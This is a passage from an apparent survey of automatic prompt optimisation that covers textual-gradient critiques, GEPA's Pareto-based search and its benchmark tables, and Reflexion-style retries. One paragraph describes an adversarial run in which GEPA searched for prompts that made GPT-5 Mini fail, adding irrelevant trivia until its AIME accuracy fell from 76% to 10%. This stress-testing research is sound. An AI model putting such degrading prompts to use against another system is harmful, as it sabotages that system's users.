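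### What written criticism lacks

A numerical gradient has a size as well as a direction. If the loss is a smooth function of the weights and the gradient isn't zero, a small enough step against the gradient will reduce the loss. Written criticism has no step size, so following it may change one word or the whole prompt. ProTeGi leaves the size of the edit to the model. The edited prompt isn't guaranteed to do better, even on the examples that led to the criticism.

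Numerical gradients also get smaller as the error shrinks, but a model asked to criticise a correct answer will usually find something to criticise. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, criticism of a wrong answer raised a prompt's accuracy from 74.1% to 88.9%, while criticism of a correct answer lowered it to 38.5%. This was an extreme case. When they optimised prompts on three benchmarks using only correct answers, the final accuracy was between 1.9 points below and 0.2 points above that of the starting prompt. STEVE, their modification of TextGrad, criticises only wrong answers and tests each edit on 20 examples that the original prompt handled correctly. It scored higher than TextGrad in nearly every setting.

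Written criticism is harder to combine than numerical gradients. A program can average two gradients, use the angle between them to measure how much they conflict, and remove the conflicting part. Darshan and Divekar (2026) point out in *When Gradients Collide* that these operations are not defined for sentences. They used TextGrad to tune a prompt for grading news summaries on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. In 6 of 10 configurations, no later prompt beat the starting instruction, "Rate from 1 to 5".

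One reason was that the advice became generic. Another model rated how closely each piece of advice focused on a single criterion. The average was 9.0 out of 10 when each criterion had its own call, and 3.7 when one call covered all four. The optimiser followed the generic advice almost as closely as the specific advice. Good instructions could also interfere with each other. When Darshan and Divekar combined the best instructions they had found for each of the four criteria in one prompt, the correlation with human grades was 0.220, compared with 0.305 for separate prompts and 0.284 for the starting prompt.

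Criticism can also become less useful as it passes back through a long system. *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes two ways this happens. If each step adds its own comments, the message may become too long for the model to use. If a model summarises the comments to keep the message short, the advice that reaches the early steps may be too vague to act on. According to the paper, 10 to 20 steps can be enough to cause either problem. *TextResNet* (2026) tested artificial chains of 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps built from HotpotQA, and found that TextGrad's performance fell rapidly with length. Summarising the criticism made the results on long chains even worse. Both papers propose replacements for TextGrad, which gave the researchers a reason to look for conditions in which it fails. But chains of this length are realistic, because agents routinely make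 more than 20 model calls on a task.

### Does it behave like gradient descent?

Despite these differences, written criticism could still work much like a gradient in practice. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* by changing parts of the procedure that would matter a great deal in gradient descent. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA, multistep arithmetic with invented operators, and Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth. They ran each configuration that accepted every new prompt 30 times, but ran those that chose between candidate prompts on a validation set only five times each, because those runs cost more.

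The first change replaced the chain of three calls (criticise the answer, criticise the prompt, edit the prompt) with one request for a better prompt. The chain did significantly better on Web of Lies, but only without validation. There was no significant difference on the other two tasks.

The second change replaced the right answers in the training examples with wrong ones. A neural network trained this way would learn to give wrong answers, but the optimised prompts showed no significant loss of accuracy on any of the three tasks. In a separate test, the researchers trained on wrong answers for 100 steps, and the model still didn't learn to reproduce them. Training on correct answers for 100 steps showed no sign of overfitting, since accuracy on the training examples levelled off after about ten steps.

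Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the criticism mostly improves general habits, such as reasoning before answering or keeping to a length limit, and seldom teaches anything specific to a question. TextGrad's own GSM8K prompt fits this explanation. After twelve steps, it included instructions to restate the problem, break it into smaller steps and check the calculations, which a model could suggest without seeing the training examples. However, the examples did help in some cases. On arithmetic and Web of Lies, optimisation with feedback beat asking a model to improve the prompt, although on Web of Lies the difference was significant only without validation.

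One of their best prompts for Web of Lies worked better because it contained a false rule. "Unknown" is occasionally the right answer to these puzzles, but the model gave it far too often, and during one step it answered "unknown" to everything. A second model, acting as the judge, wrongly marked one of these puzzles as having a definite answer for all three characters. The criticism of the answers generalised this into a claim that the puzzles "are designed to have definitive answers". The criticism of the prompt repeated the claim, and the new prompt included an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely. Accuracy rose because this rule countered the model's bias towards "unknown". When the optimiser used the true answers instead of a judge, it typically produced milder and more accurate advice, which the model often failed to follow. The false rule would presumably do badly on a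 test set with many unsolvable puzzles.

Validation helped on this task, apparently because it gave the optimiser more chances to find a good prompt. In a follow-up experiment, choosing among five candidates per step did significantly better than accepting every edit, but testing a single candidate and rejecting it if it was worse made no significant difference. The process looks more like APE's search through many candidates than like gradient descent.

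The negative results are weaker evidence for the configurations with validation, because five runs gave each comparison only a 12% chance of detecting even a large effect. Other researchers have also seen long runs do harm. In an example from Xu and colleagues, repeated refinement without verification raised accuracy to 88.9%, but after 12 steps the prompt was over 1,000 tokens long and accuracy had fallen to 73.2%. *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* found that adding training examples helped at first but later hurt. Differences between models may explain part of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5 to answer the questions, and it may have had more trouble following a long prompt than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

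### The case for the analogy

Yuksekgonul and colleagues called gradients "a metaphor" in the original TextGrad preprint, so evidence that criticism isn't literally a gradient doesn't contradict them. Some later descriptions go further, such as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey that presents textual gradients as a "formal, mathematically-inspired treatment" of feedback.

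Some papers have tried to supply the missing mathematics. *TextBO* (2025) proves that, in the limit, generating several edits and keeping the best one approximates a form of gradient ascent in the model's internal representation of text. This result depends on selecting among edits as well as on the criticism. *Graph-based Target Back-Propagation for Context Adaptation in Multi-LLM Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that, for a related method, the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. The proof assumes that the model can work out what each earlier step should have produced, and that its edits are close to the best available ones. Much of the doubt raised by the experiments is about whether models can do this reliably.

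Vassilyev and colleagues call the analogy functional, not formal, and defend it on practical grounds. They argue that learning from a few noisy examples causes similar problems whether the learner changes weights or text. If so, remedies from ordinary training should also help with prompts, and batching, replay and momentum did improve results in most of their experiments. This supports using the analogy as a source of ideas. It is weaker evidence that the remedies work for the same reasons, since a person editing a prompt by hand would also do better after looking at several failures instead of one.

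Melcer and colleagues' results count most against the narrower claim that these methods work because they pass criticism back one stage at a time. But they optimised prompts for single model calls, where only one stage separates the prompt from the answer. Passing criticism back in stages should matter more in a system with many steps, because the method has to identify which step caused the failure. TextGrad was designed for such systems, but the tests on long chains suggest that its criticism becomes less useful as the number of steps grows.

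## GEPA: evolving prompts by reflecting on failures

In Melcer and colleagues' experiments, choosing among several candidate prompts helped more than accepting every edit in turn. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a prompt optimiser of the same name, short for Genetic-Pareto, that is built around this kind of choice. Like TextGrad, it has a model read failures and rewrite the prompt. It also keeps a pool of earlier prompts, including some with mediocre average scores, and can return to any that still look promising.

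### One round of the search

GEPA needs a program with one or more prompts, a set of examples, a budget of rollouts and a feedback function. The feedback function returns a score and, where possible, text that explains it. Many metrics produce such text and then discard it. A code grader, for instance, may receive a compiler's error message but return only a zero. For a program that searched Wikipedia, Agrawal and colleagues wrote a function that listed the documents still missing after each search. For an instruction-following program, the function listed which constraints the answer had met and which it had missed.

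GEPA first splits the examples into a feedback part, which supplies material for reflection, and a selection part, which it uses only for scoring. It scores the starting program on the whole selection part and puts it in the pool as the first candidate. It then repeats six steps until the budget runs out:

1. Pick a candidate from the pool.
2. Pick one of the candidate's modules, taking the modules in turn.
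3. Run the candidate on a small batch from the feedback part, and record the trajectories, scores and feedback text. Agrawal and colleagues used batches of three.
4. Show these records and the module's current prompt to a model, which writes a new prompt.
5. Run the revised program on the same batch, and discard it unless the average score has risen.
6. Score a surviving program on the whole selection part and add it to the pool.

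At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the selection part.

The request in the fourth step instructs the model to infer a detailed description of the task from the records and to write down any specialised facts in them, since the program may not have access to those facts later. As a result, prompts can grow a great deal. In the HotpotQA program, the module that writes the second search query started with a one-line prompt naming its inputs and output. GEPA's final version for GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, included an explanation that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question is about, and an instruction to search for the missing piece instead of paraphrasing the question. One of its examples was a question about a region's population, where the first search had found only the population of a small parish.

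The booking agent from earlier illustrates the tests in steps five and six. Suppose a batch contains a restaurant request with no party size, a flight request with no date, and a hotel request with every detail. The agent guesses in the first two cases and scores one out of three. If the model adds a rule to ask when a required detail is missing, the agent may score three out of three. If the rule is instead to ask a question before every booking, the agent would get the first two cases right but the third wrong. Two out of three is still an improvement, so this prompt would also pass the batch test. The selection part should expose the problem, as long as it contains enough complete requests.

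The batch test is lenient because the model wrote the new prompt after reading about those same three examples. But it takes only six rollouts to try a rewrite, whereas scoring a candidate on a selection part of 300 examples takes 300. The test can also rarely show an improvement when a program is already good. A program that is right 95% of the time will get all three examples right in 86% of batches, and no rewrite can raise the score on those batches.

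### Choosing which prompt to revise

GEPA could always revise the candidate with the best average score. The risk is that it finds one decent approach early on and spends the rest of the budget failing to improve it. To avoid this, GEPA looks at the candidates' scores on each selection example separately. Here is a small case with three candidates and three tasks:

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
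|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

For each task, GEPA lists the candidates with the top score: A on task 1, B and C on task 2, and B on task 3. It then removes dominated candidates. One candidate dominates another if it scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. B dominates C, so GEPA drops C. B doesn't dominate A, because only A solves task 1. A and B remain and form the Pareto front. A leads on one task and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3.

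A rule based on averages would pick B every time, unless B's lead disappeared, and would rank A and C equally. B can do everything C can, but A's prompt may contain an instruction that B needs. A revision of A could keep that instruction and also handle the other two tasks.

A poor prompt can also reach the front by luck, if it is the only one to solve a hard example on a particular run. The weighting limits this effect, because GEPA will seldom revise a candidate that leads on only one example out of 300.

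Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA's selection rule by replacing it while keeping the rest of the method unchanged. They used four tasks and Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The unoptimised programs averaged 48.8%. Always revising the best candidate raised the average to 54.9%, and keeping the best four, as ProTeGi does, raised it to 54.0%. GEPA's rule raised it to 61.3%. In one of the searches they plotted, always revising the best candidate produced an improvement in the first round and none afterwards.

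### Merging two candidates

GEPA has an optional merge step for programs with several modules. If one candidate has a better prompt for writing search queries and another has a better prompt for answering, merging can put both prompts in one candidate without rewriting either.

The two candidates must share an ancestor that scores no higher than either of them, and neither can descend from the other. At least one module must have a prompt that only one of them has changed. GEPA copies each such changed prompt into the new program. If both have changed the same module's prompt, GEPA takes the version from the higher-scoring candidate. Few pairs meet these conditions, and Agrawal and colleagues allowed at most five merges per run.

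### Results on six tasks

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with other optimisers on six tasks. The programs for HotpotQA and HoVer search Wikipedia in several steps. IFBench tests whether answers obey constraints, such as using a word at least three times. In PUPA, the program must get help from an outside model without revealing the user's personal information to it. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math are sets of maths problems. The feedback part of each dataset had 45 to 150 examples, and the selection part had 45 to 300.

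The comparison on Qwen3 8B included GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that learns from differences in score within a group of answers. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per task, and GEPA had between 1,839 and 7,051. The scores are percentages on the test sets.

| Qwen3 8B | Unoptimised | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA with merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 64.3 |
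| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 28.2 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 86.3 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 52.4 |

The researchers used TextGrad instead of GRPO on GPT-4.1 Mini because they couldn't train that model's weights. The last column shows GPT-4.1 Mini's scores with the prompts that GEPA found for Qwen3 8B.

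| GPT-4.1 Mini | Unoptimised | MIPROv2 | TextGrad | GEPA | GEPA with merge | GEPA prompts from Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 58.0 | 62.3 | 69.0 | 65.7 | 65.7 |
| IFBench | 47.8 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.7 | 56.0 | 49.8 |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 48.3 | 47.7 | 51.7 | 56.7 | 54.7 |
| PUPA | 78.6 | 83.4 | 85.7 | 94.5 | 96.5 | 90.1 |
| AIME-2025 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 59.3 | 59.3 | 52.7 |
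| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 61.8 | 63.8 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 59.3 |
| Average | 53.0 | 58.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 66.4 | 62.0 |

GEPA without merging beat MIPROv2 on every task with both models, by an average of 7.0 points on Qwen3 8B and 6.6 on GPT-4.1 Mini. The abstract of the conference version (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the margin as over 10 points, which is true of some tasks but not of the average. Its example, a 12-point lead on AIME-2025, comes from Qwen3 8B. MIPROv2 lowered the program's score by 7.3 points in that test, so GEPA's gain over the unoptimised program was only 4.7 points.

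The three prompt optimisers had similar budgets but different information. MIPROv2 uses only scores. TextGrad received feedback text, but the version in this experiment couldn't use feedback about individual modules. Part of GEPA's lead may therefore come from the feedback rather than its search method.

Merging helped on average with GPT-4.1 Mini and hurt with Qwen3 8B. The worst case was IFBench on Qwen3 8B, where the merged program scored 28.2%, nearly 9 points below the unoptimised one. Merging made no difference on the maths tasks, because those programs have only one module. Agrawal and colleagues used the same merge settings for both models. They attribute the poor results to merging too early, before the search had produced candidates with different strengths, but they didn't test this explanation.

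### Prompt length and transfer between models

GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, mainly because they contained no demonstrations. Agrawal and colleagues give the overall reduction in length as about a third in one place and more than two thirds in another. GEPA's final prompts were still much longer than the ones it started with.

The prompts that GEPA found for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points. MIPROv2 and TextGrad raised it by 5.6 and 6.1 points, even though they had optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini directly. On HoVer, the transferred prompts also beat the ones that GEPA without merging had found for GPT-4.1 Mini. APE's instruction for GSM8K, by contrast, transferred badly. GEPA's prompts probably transferred better because they mostly describe the task, and facts about a task are useful to any model that can follow instructions. The gain was only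 1.1 points on LiveBench-Math, perhaps because there is less to explain about that task.

Wording can still have large effects on newer models. In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA searched for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail. The resulting prompt kept the original instructions but added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it copied the placeholder for the answer instead of replacing it with a number.

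### What the comparison with GRPO supports

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks, by 19 points on HotpotQA but by less than one on LiveBench-Math. On AIME-2025, GRPO scored 38.0% and GEPA 32.0%. The AIME test has 30 problems, which each program attempted five times, so the difference is 9 correct answers out of 150.

Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. This figure comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA took to find its best prompt. The run continued to 3,593 rollouts, and nobody could have known at 678 that no better prompt would follow. Counting whole runs, GEPA used between 3.4 and 13 times fewer rollouts. IFBench was also the task where GEPA improved Qwen3 8B least, by 1.7 points.

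In another way, the comparison understates GEPA's efficiency. GRPO's 24,000 rollouts cover only training, while GEPA's totals include scoring on the selection part, which took up most of its budget. On HoVer with Qwen3 8B, for example, the reflection model produced 50 rewrites. Testing them on batches, at six rollouts each, would have taken about 300 of the 7,051 rollouts, leaving over 95% for the selection part. GEPA needed between 79 and 737 rollouts on the feedback part to reach its best prompts.

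GRPO might also have done better with more training. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Their main GRPO runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model and needs less compute. They repeated the comparison with full fine-tuning and found a similar gap, but only on a simplified version of HoVer. All the GRPO results come from a single model with 8 billion weights.

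Longer training reversed the result in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a later paper by Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), including Agrawal. They trained Qwen3 8B with a different reinforcement-learning method. On predicting the output of code, GEPA's prompt raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.2%, while 1,100 training steps, or about 280,000 rollouts, raised it to 41.4%. On a harder version of HoVer, GEPA raised accuracy from 2.6% to 10.1%, and training raised it to 19.7%. The researchers conclude that prompt optimisation alone can't usually match the gains from changing the weights.

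Together, these results suggest that GEPA learns more from the first few thousand rollouts, and that training can overtake it given many more. Feedback text matters most when a model almost always fails. If every answer in a group scores zero, GRPO has no differences to learn from, but a message explaining where each attempt went wrong is still useful. Tiwari and colleagues tested a model on a puzzle about finding a path through a network, which it almost never solved at first. Reinforcement learning alone made hardly any progress for about 250 steps. When they alternated it with GEPA, scores began to rise after about 50 steps.

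### Independent tests

Researchers outside the GEPA project have found that its gains vary widely by task. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri et al., 2026) tested the official GEPA software on two newer open models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the new prompts. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GEPA raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%. Handwritten prompts reached 87.2% with DeepSeek and 86.8% with Qwen.

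The search that produced DeepSeek's prompt used only 445 rollouts. The starting prompt scored 0.859 on the selection examples, using a measure that combined accuracy with formatting and completion. The first rewrite scored 0.868, and a revision of that rewrite scored 0.919. Two other rewrites failed the batch test. The last rewrite scored 0.912 and stayed in the pool because it did better on some examples. Scoring the starting prompt and the three successful rewrites on 100 selection examples each took about 400 of the rollouts.

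Much of DeepSeek's improvement came from presenting answers in the form the grader expected. The new prompt included instructions to give exact values instead of decimals and to output only the final answer. Qwen got more problems right, and its responses took 31% less time. But its average input grew from about 163 tokens to 1,414, so total tokens per response rose by 63%.

On HotpotQA, the result was very different from the original paper's. GEPA made no significant difference with DeepSeek, and with Qwen it returned the starting prompt unchanged. But this version of the task was easier. Giummarra and colleagues supplied ten paragraphs with each question, including the two relevant ones, and both models already scored about 82 out of 100 for overlap with the right answer. In the original experiment, the program had to find the articles itself, and GEPA could learn from feedback about the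 ones the program had missed.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) also found that GEPA helps most when there is plenty to learn. They ran it five times per setting with Qwen3.5-4B and allowed 1,000 rollouts. GEPA gained about 19 points on TREC, where the model sorts questions into categories, and 1 to 2 points on Banking77, where it sorts bank customers' requests. GEPA gained nothing on GSM8K, where the model was already 95% accurate.

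The study mainly examined how much luck inflates the selection score of the prompt an optimiser returns. With 16 selection examples, GEPA appeared to gain 38.8 points on TREC, but the gain on 600 separate examples was 19.2. On Banking77, an apparent gain of 18.8 points was really 1.2. With 256 selection examples, the two gains never differed by more than 3 points.

Using more examples to select prompts made the scores more accurate but didn't reliably lead to better prompts. With 256 examples, GEPA found only three candidates in 1,000 rollouts and reflected a tenth as often as with 16. Even after 2,250 rollouts, the real gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 examples and 19.0 with 256. The shorter search seems to have roughly cancelled the benefit of choosing prompts more reliably.

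The number of rollouts GEPA uses for selection becomes a serious problem when the budget is small. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six optimisers 250 rollouts each on seven tasks with five models in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* GEPA returned the starting prompt in 86% of its runs. Its average score was 59.9%, compared with 59.0% for the starting prompt and 61.0% for MIPROv2. Their own optimiser, BudgetAPO, which has no separate selection part and tests every prompt on the same 10 to 30 examples, reached 63.5%. They designed it for small budgets, so the comparison favours it, but GEPA's problem follows from its own design. With a selection part of 300 examples, 250 rollouts aren't enough to score even the starting prompt. In tests with one of the five models, GEPA needed 500 rollouts to match what BudgetAPO achieved with 100.

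### Developments in 2026

In February 2026, the GEPA team released *optimize_anything*, which applies the same search to any text that a program can score, and a paper of the same name, *optimize_anything* (2026), followed in May. The GEPA project page now lists code, agent architectures and configurations alongside prompts as things the software can improve. In tests across three domains, *optany unified text optimization can outperform specialized systems* (2026) found that the search progressed faster and reached substantially higher final scores with diagnostic feedback than with scores alone. This supports the idea that feedback text explains much of GEPA's advantage over MIPROv2.

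Researchers have also used GEPA to edit an agent's whole harness. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) used it to optimise agents for Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. One of the winning versions changed the code that runs shell commands and added guidance for particular kinds of task. Editing code is riskier than editing prompts because a mistake can stop the agent from running. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a version of GEPA that could edit code produced no valid candidates in the first phase of the experiment, so the researchers continued with prompts only.

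Other work combines GEPA with reinforcement learning. Tiwari and colleagues ran GEPA after every six training steps and trained the model with several of the resulting prompts. The combination scored 43.7% on the code task and 22.9% on the harder HoVer, compared with 41.4% and 19.7% for training alone. Running GEPA once beforehand and then training with the fixed prompt gave no real benefit. The prompts and weights had also adapted to each other. In a separate test on HoVer, the trained model scored 21.2% with its own prompt but 17.9% with one GEPA had found for the untrained model. *P^2O* (2026) also uses GEPA in a training loop, to search for prompts that help with the hardest problems.

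Agrawal and colleagues suggested reducing the evaluation needed for selection by using a smaller selection set or scoring candidates on changing subsets of it. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) proposes a method meant to leave more of the budget for exploring new prompts.

### Why GEPA assumes a fixed distribution of tasks

GEPA assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones. It scores each candidate on the selection part once, when the candidate enters the pool, and uses those scores for the rest of the run. If the booking tool started to require a phone number halfway through the run, GEPA would keep choosing candidates by their old scores until the developer updated the selection part and rescored the whole pool.

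GEPA also discards much of what it has found when it chooses a final prompt. In the example with three candidates, it would return B, which has the best average, even though B fails task 1 and A solves it. A memory system could keep the lessons in A and retrieve them for tasks like task 1. GEPA keeps specialised prompts only while it is searching, so A would no longer be available if the mix of tasks later shifted towards task 1 and made A the better choice.

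Some evidence suggests that the prompts are specific to the tasks that produced them. Of Agrawal and colleagues' six tasks, only IFBench tested kinds of constraint that were deliberately left out of the training examples. GEPA's gain was smallest on IFBench for both models, at 1.7 and 4.9 points. The tasks differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. Liu and colleagues took prompts that BudgetAPO had written for five tasks, through a similar kind of reflection, and tested them on each other's tasks. On average, a prompt raised scores by 7.1 points on its own task and lowered them by 0.3 points on the others, although two instruction-following tasks benefited from each other's prompts.

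GEPA's instruction to record specialised facts can make this worse. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, GEPA optimised an agent's prompt on one group of Terminal-Bench tasks and then on a second. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first group and 195 after the second, and the new text consisted of named lessons about individual tasks. Some of it appeared to be copied from the first group's details, which fits the finding that the optimised prompt transferred badly. Such details may be harmless or even useful on a fixed set of similar tasks, but when the tasks change, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the agent still reads all of them on every task.

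## Repeated attempts at the same task: Reflexion and its successors

GEPA's prompts sometimes include details that help only on the task they came from. Those details are useful if the agent retries that task. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) presents a method built around such retries.

### How Reflexion works

1. The agent attempts a task.
2. An evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. It can be a comparison with a known answer, a set of tests, a fixed rule or another model call.
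3. After a failure, a model reads the trajectory, the result and any earlier reflections, then writes what went wrong and what to do next time.
4. The system adds this reflection to the agent's context, usually keeping only the last one to three.
5. The environment returns to its starting state and the agent tries again, until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

In one example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1 and picked up the mug, but then walked to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. The model then wrote a reflection that included the lamp's location and a plan to go to desk 1 first. On the second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

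### The 2023 results

Shinn and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-3 on 134 ALFWorld tasks. The environment signalled only when a task was complete, so a handwritten rule ended an attempt after more than 30 actions, or after the agent had repeated an action with the same result more than three times. With reflections, the agent completed 130 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. Its success rate was about 22 percentage points higher than that of an agent that restarted under the same rule but wrote no reflections.

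On 100 HotpotQA questions, the agent learned after each attempt whether its answer matched the known answer, but it didn't see that answer. For a GPT-4 agent that searched Wikipedia, Reflexion raised accuracy from 39% to 51%. Agents that retried without reflections never solved a question they had failed on the first attempt.

For programming, the agent wrote up to six tests of its own and stopped revising its program once it passed them. The final program was then graded on separate tests. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, accuracy rose from 80% with GPT-4 alone to 91%. On MBPP, a similar set, it fell from 80% to 77%. The agent's own tests were less reliable on MBPP, where 16% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1% on HumanEval.

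An experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems separated the effects of tests and reflections. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with both tests and reflections. With tests but no reflections, it still solved 60%. With reflections but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it couldn't tell when a program was already correct and kept editing. Each eight-point difference amounts to four problems, so the evidence is weak.

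Reflexion made no clear progress on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and the researchers stopped after four attempts per task. The agent wrote unhelpful reflections and didn't try enough different searches.

### Why a gain from retries is different

An experiment with retries tests the agent on the same task it learned from. Suppose the booking agent from earlier fails and writes the reflection "this booking is for five people". The second attempt succeeds, but the lesson is useless for the next customer. "Ask how many people are coming" would also fix the booking and would help with later ones, but the retry score would be the same for both lessons. Shinn and colleagues' reflection about desk 1 is mostly specific to its own task, since the lamp may be somewhere else in another room.

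A correct stopping signal also raises the score by itself, because the agent retries only the tasks it got wrong, and further attempts cannot lower the score. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured this effect by letting models revise their answers up to twice. In one version, revision stopped once the model's answer matched the known correct answer, while in the other the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

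| Test and model | First answer | Known answer stops the revision | Model decides, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K), GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| School maths (GSM8K), GPT-4 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| Common sense, GPT-3.5 | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| Common sense, GPT-4 | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4 | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The common-sense questions have five options each. If GPT-3.5 had picked at random among the options it hadn't tried, two more guesses would have fixed half of its wrong answers and raised its accuracy to about 88%. It scored 89.7% with the stopping signal, so this gain is hardly evidence of self-correction.

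### Self-correction in newer models

Huang and colleagues concluded that models in 2023 struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, because they couldn't judge whether the reasoning was right. Newer models do better on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by having them revise their answers without any feedback. The largest gains were on SAT, a logic problem in which a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. On a set of difficult reasoning problems, Gemini gained only 1.4 points. The study compared revised answers with a single first answer, so it doesn't show that revising is better than using the same computation to generate several fresh answers.

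Revision still does harm in many cases. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Zhang writes the change in accuracy as

Δ = (1 − a) r − a h

where a is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and h is the share of right answers that it spoils. Llama 3.1 70B fixed 35% of its wrong answers on reading comprehension and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. But it started at 89% accuracy, so it had far more right answers to spoil, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. With the same two rates, a model that started at 60% would have gained about 11 points.

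Reflexion depends on the same kind of judgement when the model evaluates itself. In one experiment in *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion weights judged every one of its answers correct, so it never wrote a reflection or retried. Reflexion looked like one of the better methods in that test because it used little compute. Forcing the model to retry lowered its score below that of a single attempt.

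### Reflection compared with plain retries

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Reflexion with plain retries, allowing each up to six attempts per task. On WebShop, reflections raised the share of tasks solved from 39% to 55% with GPT-5.4 nano, but lowered it from 50% to 46% with GLM-4.7-FlashX. On MiniWoB, a set of small browser tasks, Reflexion also helped the first model and hurt the second. Modified versions of two later memory methods each did worse than plain retries in at least one setting.

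Bai and colleagues also repeated the HotpotQA experiment with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. Without reflections, accuracy rose from 36% to 50% over five attempts. With reflections, accuracy was slightly higher on attempts two to four but finished at 49%. This contradicts the 2023 result that plain retries never helped, though the models differ.

On ALFWorld, the agent solved 81.3% of tasks when its reflections were hidden on a random quarter of later attempts, compared with 76.1% when they were always shown. A wrong diagnosis can lead the agent to repeat a failed approach, whereas a fresh attempt may take a different one. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found a similar problem in small programming models, which tended to write nearly the same program again after seeing their previous one. Reflection reduced this tendency, but it did no better than fresh attempts and used at least 2.5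 times as many output tokens.

Reflection looks more useful when the feedback identifies the mistake. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) had 12 recent models write programs for optimisation problems using a prescribed algorithm. Reflective retries succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 39% for fresh starts. When a judge had explained how a program departed from the algorithm, the next reflective attempt passed every check in 41 of 44 cases. In most of the remaining failures, the solution wasn't good enough and the feedback only told the model to improve it. The reflective agent also received its previous code, which the fresh starts didn't, so reflection may not explain the whole difference.

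### GEPA as a search for better answers

TextGrad can revise a single answer repeatedly, and GEPA can do something similar for a whole set of tasks. Agrawal and colleagues used every task they wanted to solve for both feedback and selection, deliberately letting GEPA "overfit" to them. This is reasonable if the goal is to solve these tasks well, not to find a prompt for future ones. A lesson from one task can still help with another.

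They tried this on kernels, the small programs that carry out heavy calculations on specialised chips. For an AMD processor, they measured mean vector utilisation, roughly how much of the chip's capacity for parallel arithmetic the kernels use on average. The agent used GPT-4o and could refine each kernel up to ten times after seeing compiler errors and speed measurements.

| Method | Mean vector utilisation (%) |
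|---|---|
| Sequential refinement | 4.25 |
| With passages retrieved from technical manuals | 16.33 |
| With retrieved passages and MIPROv2 | 19.03 |
| GEPA, searching on the same tasks | 30.52 |
| One GEPA prompt for every kernel | 26.85 |

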